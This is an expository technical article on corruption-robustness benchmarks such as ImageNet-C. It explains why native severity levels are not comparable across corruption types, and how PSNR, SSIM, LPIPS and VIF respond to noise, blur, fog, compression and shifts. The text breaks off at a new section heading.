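# Image quality metrics as a common scale for the severity of image corruptions

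## Severity levels in corruption benchmarks and why they are hard to compare

An image corruption benchmark measures how well a computer vision model performs on degraded pictures. Its builders take photographs with known labels, degrade them in software with effects such as noise, blur, fog or compression, and record how often the model still identifies the object correctly. Each effect is called a corruption type and has several severity levels, usually numbered 1 to 5. The builders choose the settings for each type separately and by hand, so level 3 fog is not necessarily as severe as level 3 noise. Image quality metrics, which measure how much a degraded picture differs from its clean original, could provide a common scale. Researchers have used them both to describe existing levels and to set new ones. Whether the metrics succeed depends on how "equally severe" is defined, and there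 is more than one possible definition.

### The design of ImageNet-C

The model for most later benchmarks is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and applies 15 corruption types in four groups:

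- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Every type has five native severity levels, so the benchmark holds 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range of strengths as running "from negligible to pulverizing". Some types also vary at random within a level, so no two images get the same fog cloud. Models should not be trained on these corruptions. For tuning, the benchmark supplies four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

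In the code, each severity level selects an entry from a short list of settings. An adapted copy in the software library yamle has these lists for full-size images. Gaussian noise has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian blur has widths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels, and JPEG compression has quality settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7. Fog has two numbers per level, one for the amount of fog and one for its texture, and snow has seven. These settings share no unit, and the steps can be uneven even within one type of corruption. For example, fog has the same amount setting at levels 3 and 4 and differs only in texture.

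Fog and contrast are a rare pair that can be compared directly, because both reduce the contrast of the original picture. The contrast corruption multiplies each pixel's distance from the image average by 0.4 at level 1 and by 0.05 at level 5. The fog code adds a cloud pattern and then scales down the whole image. In a picture whose brightest value is 1, this leaves the original scene with 0.4 of its contrast at level 1 and 0.25 at level 5. The two corruptions therefore reduce the scene's contrast equally at level 1, but at level 5 the contrast corruption leaves a fifth as much as fog does, although fog also covers the scene with clouds.

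Even for one corruption type, the same severity level can mean different amounts of corruption in different editions of the benchmark. For CIFAR-10-C, a sister dataset of 32-pixel images in ten object classes, the same code sets level 5 Gaussian noise to a standard deviation of 0.10, which is lower than level 2 in ImageNet-C.

### An ordinal index

A native severity level is therefore an ordinal index. Within a corruption type, a higher number should mean a stronger effect, but the number doesn't indicate how much stronger, or how the type compares with any other. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, explicitly tests this ordering. Each corruption type has a declared image statistic, whose mean over 20 fixed test images must keep moving in one direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight of the nine types pass directly. The test can catch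 levels that are out of order within a type, but it doesn't show whether level 2 of one type matches level 2 of another.

Full-reference metrics can measure how much an image is degraded at a given severity level. They compare the degraded image with its clean original and return a single number, whereas no-reference metrics use only the degraded image. Full-reference metrics suit corruption benchmarks because a clean original always exists. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared pixel error in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between the internal features that a neural network computes for the two images, weighted to fit human judgements of similarity,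 and equals 0 for identical images. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates the share of the original's visual information that survives in the degraded copy.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, used three of these metrics to compare two programs that are both called "Gaussian blur". One is the extra blur type from ImageNet-C. The other is from a set of 24 distortions, each with five levels, that Agnolucci, Galteri and colleagues (2023) assembled in *ARNIQA* to train a no-reference quality metric. Becker and colleagues applied both blurs to photographs from COCO, a standard object detection dataset, and averaged the scores.

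| Native level | ImageNet-C blur, PSNR (dB) | ARNIQA blur, PSNR (dB) | ImageNet-C blur, LPIPS | ARNIQA blur, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

Level 1 of the ARNIQA Gaussian blur leaves the image practically unchanged, with a PSNR of 50 and an LPIPS of 0. Level 3 is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C Gaussian blur, level 4 is about as strong as level 2, and level 5 falls between levels 4 and 5. This alignment holds for both PSNR and LPIPS, but not for SSIM. At level 5, 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for the ImageNet-C blur and 0.393 for the ARNIQA blur. Because the two blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS, this twelvefold gap seems more likely to come from how the SSIM values were computed than from a difference between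 the images.

The two severity scales differ because they serve different purposes. ImageNet-C is a stress test for classifiers, while research on image quality needs levels that people can tell apart, mostly in pictures someone might want to keep. Agnolucci and colleagues sample mild levels more often than strong ones, reasoning that a picture uploaded to a social platform is unlikely to be degraded beyond recognition.

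### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their types were not equally hard. They note that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. Their remedy leaves the levels alone and adjusts the scores instead. Let E be a model's top-1 error, the share of images on which its first guess is wrong. The corruption error of a model *f* on corruption type *c* adds up the errors over the five levels *s* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

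$$
\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}
$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scores 76.7. A variant, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean images to measure how much accuracy the model loses under corruption. By this measure, ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet.

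Dividing by AlexNet's error gives some corruptions more weight in the mCE than others. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong under brightness, 81.9% under fog and 92.3% under impulse noise. A model with an error of 50% on all three would have corruption errors of 88, 61 and 54. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as one point on impulse noise. A model that got every image wrong would score 177 on brightness and 108 on impulse noise.

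The division adjusts for how much difficulty one old network, AlexNet, had with each corruption type, but not for how strong the corruption looks. If AlexNet were unusually fragile under noise, every later model would get a better score on noise, regardless of how the noisy images looked to a person.

The choice of baseline affects which corruptions a model appears weak against, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results show. They write that "any baseline will do", which is true for putting models on a shared reference. With AlexNet as the baseline, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 on fog and 80 on Gaussian noise, which suggests a particular weakness to noise. VGG-19, a network from 2014, has 75 and 89. If VGG-19 were the baseline instead, ResNet-50 would score about 88 on fog and 90 on noise, which removes most of the gap.

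### Five meanings of "equally severe"

Two corrupted images can be equally severe in at least five senses:

- equal pixel change: the pixel values have moved equally far from the original;
- equal visible change: a person who sees each image beside its original finds the difference equally large;
- equal rated quality: people who grade the images give them the same mark;
- equal recognizability: people can still name the object equally often;
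- equal machine error: a particular model gets the label wrong equally often.

Pixel change, visible change, rated quality and recognizability can easily differ. Brightening a whole photograph shifts nearly every pixel, yet the object usually stays easy to see. A small increase in colour saturation can be obvious without lowering the picture's rated quality much. Quality and recognizability differ most in mildly degraded images, where a viewer may dislike the compression blocks around a dog but still be sure that it is a dog.

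The fifth sense depends on the model and the method used with it. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests a technique that gives each image a set of candidate labels instead of a single guess, with the cut-off for inclusion tuned on clean images. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the right label. At level 5 of ImageNet-C, coverage was 0.746 for brightness and 0.053 for contrast. Brightness at level 5 was easier for the system than fog at level 3, where coverage was 0.629. Coverage for fog and contrast also follows the arithmetic of their settings, with similar values at level 3 (0.629 and 0.600) and very different ones at level 5 (0.360 and 0.053). Part of the drop for contrast comes from the technique itself, since about three quarters of the label sets for contrast at level 5 were empty. Another system could rank the corruption types differently.

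PSNR measures severity in the first sense directly, while SSIM, LPIPS and VIF are meant to capture the second and third. None of the four measures recognizability or machine error, so only experiments can establish a link to either. Becker and colleagues therefore call their metric scores "descriptive rather than predictive", because the scores describe how strong a distortion is and can't be used as a substitute for the difficulty of the task.

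### Where the choice matters

The mismatch in severity between corruption types at the same level matters first for averages. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of models that may decline to answer, pools all 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C into one test set per level. Performance across these sets gives a curve against "severity". The curve fairly summarizes performance on the benchmark's own levels, but each point mixes mild and harsh images, and the mixture changes from one level to the next because some types strengthen faster than others. A model that is good at the types that strengthen quickly will look robust to severity in general.

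Comparisons between corruption types are even less reliable. Suppose a model loses 20 points of accuracy on fog and 40 on Gaussian noise, both at level 3. The model may handle noise badly, or level 3 noise may be the stronger corruption. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of equal severity, and the conclusion can depend on which definition is used. If the corruptions are matched by pixel change, the comparison shows how much each one misleads the model for the same amount of numerical damage. If they are matched by how recognizable the images are to people, it shows whether the model fails where people succeed, which is closer to what most readers mean by "weakness". Matching them by the same model's error would not work, because it would by definition remove the difference being studied.

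The third consequence is that a "wrong" answer is no longer evidence of a defect in the model once the corruption has hidden the object. The benchmark still counts the answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the clean photograph. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) encountered this problem in testing methods that remove a chosen concept from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It used ImageNet-C corruptions as the concepts, so after removal the model should classify the corrupted image as well as the clean version. The paper left out level 5 because at that strength the degradation "often obscures the target object". As evidence, it gives sample images with fog, frost and Gaussian noise, and the accuracy of the model CLIP, which fell most at level 5.

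One group discards level 5 images as too damaged to classify, but other researchers test only on them. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adjust themselves to new data during use, reports experiments on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at level 5 only, in line with earlier work in that area.

Dropping level 5 is a sensible precaution, but a single cutoff on the benchmark's own severity scale is imprecise. It removes brightness at level 5, where the label sets in *Predicted Class Correction* still included the correct label for three-quarters of images, but keeps contrast at level 4, where images retain a tenth of their original contrast. A cutoff based on recognizability would fall at a different level for each corruption type, and finding it would require tests with human viewers.

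## How PSNR and SSIM respond to noise, blur, fog and compression

PSNR and SSIM are the most widely used full-reference metrics. Both are simple enough to calculate by hand for small cases, and a few such cases show that the metrics can rank the same two corruptions in opposite orders.

### The PSNR formula

For an original image *x* and a degraded copy *y*, each with *N* pixels, the mean squared error (MSE) and the PSNR are

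$$
\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}
$$

Here *x_i* and *y_i* are the values of pixel *i* in the two images, and *L* is the range of possible pixel values, which is 255 for 8-bit images and 1 when values run from 0 to 1. Doubling the MSE lowers the PSNR by about 3 dB, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 10 dB.

PSNR ignores where the errors are and whether they are positive or negative. Wang and Bovik (2009) illustrate this in *Mean Squared Error* with two copies of one photograph. They added the same amount to every pixel of the first copy, which only makes it brighter, and randomly added or subtracted that amount at each pixel of the second, which makes it grainy. Both copies have an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22.1 dB, but the SSIM is 0.982 for the brighter copy and 0.403 for the grainy one.

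### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, based SSIM on the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. A loss of structure should then matter more than a change in lighting. SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time, using three terms:

$$
l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad
c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\qquad
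s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}
$$

The means μ_x and μ_y are the average pixel values of the window in the original and the degraded image. The standard deviations σ_x and σ_y measure local contrast. The covariance σ_xy is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The luminance (brightness) term *l*, the contrast term *c* and the structure (pattern) term *s* each equal 1 when the windows match in that property.

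The constants keep the fractions stable when a denominator is close to zero. Wang and colleagues set C₁ = (0.01*L*)², C₂ = (0.03*L*)² and C₃ = C₂/2, and call the first two choices "somewhat arbitrary". On a 0 to 1 scale, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. Multiplying the three terms gives the SSIM of one window, and the score of the whole image is the average over all *M* window positions *j*:

$$
\mathrm{SSIM}_j=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},\qquad
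\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{SSIM}_j
$$

The standard window is 11 by 11 pixels. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels gives more weight to pixels near the centre. The window moves across the image one pixel at a time.

### Noise, blur and haze worked by hand

The following cases all use pixel values from 0 to 1.

**Noise.** Level 1 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08. Its MSE is 0.08² = 0.0064, which gives a PSNR of 21.9 dB regardless of what the picture shows, apart from a small correction for values cut off at 0 and 1. The SSIM does depend on the picture. In a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, σ_x is 0 and σ_xy is about 0, while the noise alone supplies σ_y² = 0.0064. The mean is unchanged, so the score is

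$$
\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{0.0009}{0.0064+0.0009}\approx 0.12
$$

The same noise on a strongly patterned patch, with σ_x = 0.25, gives an SSIM of 0.95. This difference has a basis in perception, as Wang and Bovik show with a portrait in which evenly spread noise looks severe on the smooth skin of the face but is barely noticeable in textured areas. But the flat patch's SSIM is already 0.12 at level 1, so it has little room to fall as the noise gets stronger. By level 5 it has dropped only to 0.006, while the PSNR has fallen by about 13.5 dB.

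The score of a flat patch also depends heavily on C₂, which can vary with the software. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, note that the scikit-image library assumes by default that decimal pixel values run from −1 to 1. This makes *L* equal to 2 and C₂ four times as large, which raises the flat patch's score from 0.12 to 0.36. Such settings may be one reason published SSIM values for the same corruption conflict.

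**Blur.** Blur lowers SSIM only at edges and in texture. It leaves a flat patch unchanged, so the SSIM there stays at 1. If blur removes a fine texture with σ_x = 0.1, the patch's SSIM falls to 0.0009/(0.01 + 0.0009), or about 0.08.

Suppose four fifths of a picture is flat sky and one fifth is this fine texture. A blur that erases the texture gives an MSE of 0.002 over the whole picture, a PSNR of 27 dB and an SSIM of about 0.82. Noise with the same MSE gives the same PSNR but an SSIM of only about 0.43, even though the texture is still there. The blurred image therefore gets the higher SSIM even when the lost texture is what identifies the object.

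A simplified fog replaces each pixel value *x* with 0.5*x* + 0.5, which halves the contrast and moves every pixel towards white. For an image with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the error at each pixel is 0.5(1 − *x*), so the MSE is 0.25 × (0.55² + 0.25²) = 0.091 and the PSNR is 10.4 dB. If SSIM is computed over the whole image as one window, the rise in the mean from 0.45 to 0.725 gives a luminance term of 0.90. The standard deviation halves but the pattern stays the same, so contrast and structure together give 0.80. The SSIM is 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.72. With the small windows SSIM normally uses, the score would be lower in a photograph with large dark areas, because fog changes their brightness most.

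By PSNR, the haze is far worse than the noise, because its MSE is 14 times as high. SSIM can reverse this order. On a flat patch, it is 0.72 for the haze and 0.12 for the noise. In windows with a mean of 0.45, the noise has the lower SSIM only where σ_x is below about 0.09. SSIM could therefore rank the two corruptions differently for a portrait in front of a plain wall and a photograph of a forest.

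PSNR also handles changes in brightness poorly. Replacing every pixel of the example image with the mean value, 0.45, removes all of the picture's content, yet the resulting grey image has a PSNR of 12.0 dB, higher than the 10.4 dB of the hazy but readable image. SSIM ranks the two correctly, as the grey image scores only 0.01 when SSIM is computed over the whole image as one window.

### How closely the two metrics are related

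Despite these disagreements, PSNR and SSIM have a close mathematical link, which Horé and Ziou (2010) derived in *Image quality metrics*. They assumed that the corruption leaves the mean brightness unchanged, and they dropped the small constants. Keeping C₂, their relation for a single window becomes

$$
\frac{\mathrm{SSIM}}{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\mathrm{MSE}}
$$

SSIM thus measures the local squared error relative to the amount of pattern that the two windows still share. The same error lowers SSIM a lot in a flat patch, where the numerator is only 0.0009, and little in a strongly patterned one. For a fixed covariance, PSNR rises almost linearly with SSIM between SSIM values of 0.2 and 0.8, by about 2 dB for each 0.1.

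Horé and Ziou conclude that PSNR can be predicted from SSIM and vice versa, but this is true only when the covariance between the original and corrupted images is known. Noise leaves this covariance roughly unchanged, while blur reduces it. Haze doesn't fit the relation because it changes the mean. In Horé and Ziou's tests on noise, blur and two kinds of compression, SSIM's luminance term, which compares the means of the two images, never fell below 0.991.

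They also measured how sensitive each metric is to each kind of degradation. For each kind, they degraded photographs from the Kodak image collection at four settings and computed an F-score, which divides the variance between the average scores at the four settings by the variance among images at the same setting. A high F-score means the metric clearly separates the settings. PSNR was more sensitive than SSIM to Gaussian noise, and SSIM was more sensitive to JPEG compression. The two were about equally sensitive to Gaussian blur and to JPEG2000, a later compression format. Both metrics were most sensitive to noise.

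The formulas explain part of this result. Noise of a given strength gives nearly the same PSNR in every photograph, so the variance among images is tiny and the F-score is large. The result also depends on the choice of settings. The noise had standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.22, a range of about 17 dB, whereas the JPEG quality settings ran from 90 down to 30, all milder than the mildest in ImageNet-C. The experiment used no human ratings, so it can't show which metric's response is closer to what people see.

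### Photographs with equal PSNR

Comparing the SSIM of real pictures that have the same PSNR shows how the metrics differ. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each distortion until the MSE was 210 on the 8-bit scale. Wang and Bovik did the same with a portrait of Einstein at an MSE of about 309.

| Distortion | SSIM, boat (24.9 dB) | SSIM, Einstein (about 23.2 dB) |
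|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.917 | 0.928 |
| Impulse noise | 0.775 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 0.705 | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 0.576 |

The brightened and contrast-stretched pictures look much better than the others, a difference that SSIM captures and PSNR can't. The other distortions differ less, and the table alone doesn't show whether a blurred boat with an SSIM of 0.705 looks as good as a compressed one at 0.695.

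### Why JPEG usually scores as mild

JPEG has a low SSIM in the table because the images were compressed heavily enough to match the error of the other distortions. At more usual settings, JPEG scores as a mild corruption on both metrics because of how the format discards information.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the weight of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. This rounding, called quantization, causes most of the loss. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so many of their weights become zero. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

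Wang and Bovik note that transforms like the one from pixels to wave-pattern weights preserve squared error, so the squared error in a block's pixels equals the squared rounding error in its weights. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step and removes only weights smaller than half a step. In most photographs the fine patterns have small weights, so losing them adds little to the MSE.

SSIM stays fairly high for related reasons. With the standard quantization table, the average brightness of a block changes by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale at quality 25 (ImageNet-C severity 1) and about 7 at quality 7 (severity 5). The luminance term therefore stays close to 1 except in very dark areas. The covariance stays high because strong edges have large weights that remain after rounding. Smooth blocks mostly stay smooth, so SSIM does not fall there as it does with noise.

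Fine texture is the exception. Wang and colleagues compressed a photograph of buildings from 24 bits per pixel to 0.27, which gave a PSNR of 22.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.71. A picture of the ocean at 0.30 bits per pixel scored 30.9 dB and 0.89. The roof tiles on the buildings turned into smooth patches. The pixel errors there were not necessarily larger than elsewhere, but nearly all the detail was gone, and the map of local SSIM values showed the loss more clearly than the map of pixel errors. The compressed buildings have almost the same PSNR as the level 1 noise in the worked example, so a PSNR value alone is little help in identifying the kind of damage.

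### Small shifts and warps

Both metrics compare pixels at the same position in the two images, so any movement of the picture lowers their scores. ImageNet-C's elastic transformation, which warps the image locally, can therefore score poorly even when the object is easy to recognize.

Moving an image sideways by a few pixels leaves the mean and contrast of most windows almost unchanged, but light and dark areas no longer line up with the original, so the covariance falls. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels is the extreme case, because a shift of one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. The PSNR is then 0 dB and the SSIM is −0.996, close to its minimum, although the two patterns can be impossible to tell apart on a screen.

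The SSIM scores of ordinary photographs fall less, but still noticeably. The Einstein portrait scored about 0.40 after a small sideways shift and 0.55 after a slight rotation, both lower than after heavy JPEG compression (0.58). Wang and Bovik consider this a drawback that contradicts the idea behind SSIM, since a small shift doesn't change the structure of the objects in the scene.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice small image shifts. They showed 30 participants pairs of 256-pixel image crops side by side and asked if the two were the same. Participants, who knew there might be a shift, called the pair identical in 93% of cases with no shift, 81% with a one-pixel shift and 56% with a two-pixel shift.

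Ghildyal and Liu then took sets of one original and two distorted versions, and recorded which version each metric scored as closer to the original. Shifting both distorted versions by one pixel reversed SSIM's ranking of them in 3.2% of the 256-pixel sets, and a three-pixel shift reversed it in 13.7%. For squared error, which ranks images exactly as PSNR does, the figures were 3.6% and 10.8%. On 64-pixel images, closer in size to CIFAR-10-C's, a one-pixel shift reversed 13.1% of SSIM's rankings. Larger shifts can make the scores nearly useless for judging quality. In *A Shift-insensitive Full Reference Image Quality Assessment Model* (2020), shifting the original by ten pixels reduced the rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings to below 0.2 on CSIQ, a database of rated images.

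A variant called CW-SSIM is less sensitive to small shifts because of how it compares wavelet coefficients, which describe local patterns at several scales. It gives the shifted Einstein portrait 0.93 and the compressed one 0.63. But in Ghildyal and Liu's test on 64-pixel images, a one-pixel shift still reversed 11.3% of its choices.

### Dark areas and misleading SSIM maps

SSIM also penalizes a given change in brightness more in dark areas, because its luminance term responds to relative changes. Wang and colleagues justified this by Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is roughly proportional to its strength. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) object in *Understanding SSIM* that Weber's law applies to a stimulus against its background within one image, not to a comparison between two images.

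They show the consequence with images of a single shade. A black image and one with a grey level of 2 out of 255 are hard to tell apart, but their SSIM is only 0.62. If the grey level is 26, which is still very dark, the SSIM with black drops to about 0.01. White and a grey at 80% of white are easy to tell apart, but they score 0.98.

The same bias appears in maps of local SSIM values for photographs. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller describe several examples, most of them from CSIQ:

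- With evenly spread noise, the map shows the greatest damage in dark regions, where they find the noise harder to see.
- In a heavily blurred picture of the sun, small differences in dark areas stand out, while the map nearly misses a large drop in the sun's brightness.
- In a JPEG image with badly damaged detail, a slight change of grey level in the dark regions dominates the map.
- With reduced contrast, the map shows high similarity in bright regions, where the visible change is arguably largest.

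They also found high SSIM values along strong edges, even where the error was the same on and around the edge, as expected from the formula for windows with high covariance. Most software converts the image to grey before computing SSIM, so two clearly different colours with the same grey value count as identical.

These are selected examples that the two researchers judged by eye, so they don't establish how often SSIM maps are misleading. They still matter for a common severity scale, since two photographs with the same corruption can get different scores just because one is darker. Averaging over a dataset hides these differences but doesn't remove them.

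### Ranking quality is a different task

Much of this criticism arguably misses the purpose of SSIM, which Wang and colleagues designed to predict perceived quality. They tested it on 344 compressed images that people had rated from "Bad" to "Excellent", and it predicted the ratings better than PSNR on every measure they used. A metric can do well on such tests by ranking images correctly, even if a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for fog as for noise.

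Later evidence supports this reply, within limits. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 versions of SSIM with human ratings, using rank correlation, which equals 1 when the metric and the raters put the images in the same order. The version in the TensorFlow library reached 0.925 on a database with five distortion types (blur, white noise and three related to compression). It reached only 0.628 on a database with 24 types, including changes of brightness, contrast and colour saturation. On the compression distortions alone in that second database, it reached 0.917. SSIM is therefore a good guide to quality within a familiar family of distortions, but a weaker one across a wide mixture like the one in ImageNet-C.

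The reply doesn't settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues themselves called tests across different distortions "critical" for judging a metric. A metric can also have a high rank correlation and still score some distortion types systematically differently from others. If a database contains both very mild and very strong versions of each distortion, a metric can order most images correctly while scoring every noisy image somewhat too low.

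Converting SSIM scores into predicted ratings with a fitted curve helps only partly, because a curve fitted to one dataset can be inaccurate on another. Venkataramanan and colleagues fitted a curve to one set of rated images, and its typical error on those images was 0.116 on a rating scale from 0 to 1. A curve fitted to a video database had an error of 0.464 on the same images.

Dohmen and colleagues come closest to testing whether equally strong distortions get equal scores. They applied 11 distortions at five strengths to 100 magnetic resonance images of the brain, after six experienced researchers had helped to make the strengths comparable across types. The median scores over all strengths still differed widely:

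| Distortion | Median PSNR (dB) | Median SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 38.3 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5 | 0.58 |
| Elastic warp | 30.9 | 0.92 |
| Sideways and vertical shift | 21.2 | 0.72 |
| Brightness shift | 17.7 | 0.29 |

Noise and elastic warp have almost the same PSNR but very different SSIM. Blur scores as nearly harmless on both metrics, and Dohmen and colleagues conclude that both underestimate it. The brightness shift has an SSIM of 0.29 on the brain images, compared with 0.99 on the boat image, probably because the brain images have a black background, where any added brightness makes the luminance term drop sharply.

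Medical scans differ from everyday photographs, and the matching relied on only six people, so these numbers don't transfer directly to ImageNet-C. But the SSIM formula gives noise a low score in any picture with large smooth areas. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for motion and depth estimation that tunes its corruptions to a target SSIM, sets a separate threshold for noise.

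## How LPIPS and VIF work and where their scales stop being comparable

LPIPS compares neural network features, and VIF estimates how much visual information survives the corruption. In their designers' own tests, both predicted human judgements better than PSNR and SSIM. But neither puts all corruption types on one scale, and the two treat a loss of contrast, which is a large part of fog's effect, very differently.

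### LPIPS step by step

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on networks trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG. At each position in an image, every layer of such a network produces a list of numbers called activations. Each number belongs to a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction. LPIPS takes four steps:

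1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that the squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, and add up the squares.
4. Average the result over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

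As a formula, for an original *x* and a degraded copy *y*:

$$
\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p=1}^{N_l}\left\lVert a_l\odot\left(\hat{x}_{lp}-\hat{y}_{lp}\right)\right\rVert_2^2
$$

Here *N_l* is the number of positions in layer *l*, the hatted terms are the normalized lists at position *p*, *a_l* holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The VGG version has 1,472 channel weights. Versions built on different networks have different scales, so an LPIPS score is hard to interpret without the name of the network.

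The second step matters for fog, which lowers contrast. Suppose a layer has only two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. Dividing by the length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the picture loses half its contrast and the activations fall to 1.5 and 2, the normalized values are still 0.6 and 0.8, so the difference is zero. If noise changes the activations to 4 and 3 instead, the normalized values become 0.8 and 0.6, and the unweighted squared difference is 0.08. Real networks add constants inside each layer, so a change of contrast doesn't cancel completely. But the calculation is still more sensitive to changes in the mix of patterns than to changes in their overall strength.

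### What the human choices taught the weights

The channel weights come from a large experiment. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of a photograph, 64 pixels square, with two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. People took about 3 seconds per choice on average. The distortions included 20 basic types, 308 combinations of two types, and the artifacts of 96 neural networks. During training, LPIPS computes each copy's distance from the original, and a small network turns the two distances into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions better match people's choices, while the classification network stays fixed.

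These data suit a common scale in one respect. The two copies could have different distortions, so people had to compare noise with blur, or a warp with compression, which rating single images doesn't require.

Zhang and colleagues scored each metric by the share of human choices it agreed with. People often disagree, so a person would score 73.9% on average, while guessing would score 50%. Without trained weights, AlexNet's features reached 68.9%, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for squared error. Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020) later recomputed the AlexNet version's scores in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*. The trained weights raised its agreement from 71.9% to 75.3% on conventional distortions, but only from 69.0% to 69.5% over the whole collection.

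The experiment included changes of lightness and contrast but left out much of what ImageNet-C contains, such as fog, snow and frost. Zhang and colleagues also kept the patches small, partly to limit the influence of what the picture shows. A patch of that size from a high-resolution photograph will often contain only part of an object, and participants did not have to name any objects. The weights therefore reflect how similar small pieces of an image look, not whether a viewer could still recognize an object in thick fog.

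People's choices between two copies show which one looks closer to the original, but not by how much, so an image with an LPIPS of 0.4 doesn't necessarily look twice as bad as one with 0.2.

### Measuring severity with a classifier's features

ImageNet-C tests image classifiers, and LPIPS measures severity with the features of an image classifier. AlexNet and VGG were trained on ImageNet, which also supplies the benchmark's photographs, and AlexNet's error is the baseline for the corruption error. A corruption that strongly changes AlexNet's features will probably raise both the AlexNet version of LPIPS and AlexNet's error rate, so matching corruption types by this version would partly match them by their effect on AlexNet's error rate. For the same reason, LPIPS should show some correlation with the errors of similar networks, regardless of how the images look to people.

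The circularity is only partial. LPIPS measures how far a network's features move, and they can move a long way without changing its prediction. Training on class labels doesn't seem essential. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, matched human judgments about as well as networks trained with labels. Networks with random weights did much worse. Building LPIPS on label-free features would remove part of the overlap with the classifiers under test.

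The evidence conflicts on whether networks that classify images better also measure similarity better. Across networks trained on different tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between classification performance and agreement with human choices. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a later result that more accurate classifiers can have features that match human judgements less well. Replacing AlexNet with a modern, more accurate network might therefore make LPIPS worse.

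### Fog, zoom and noise under three metrics

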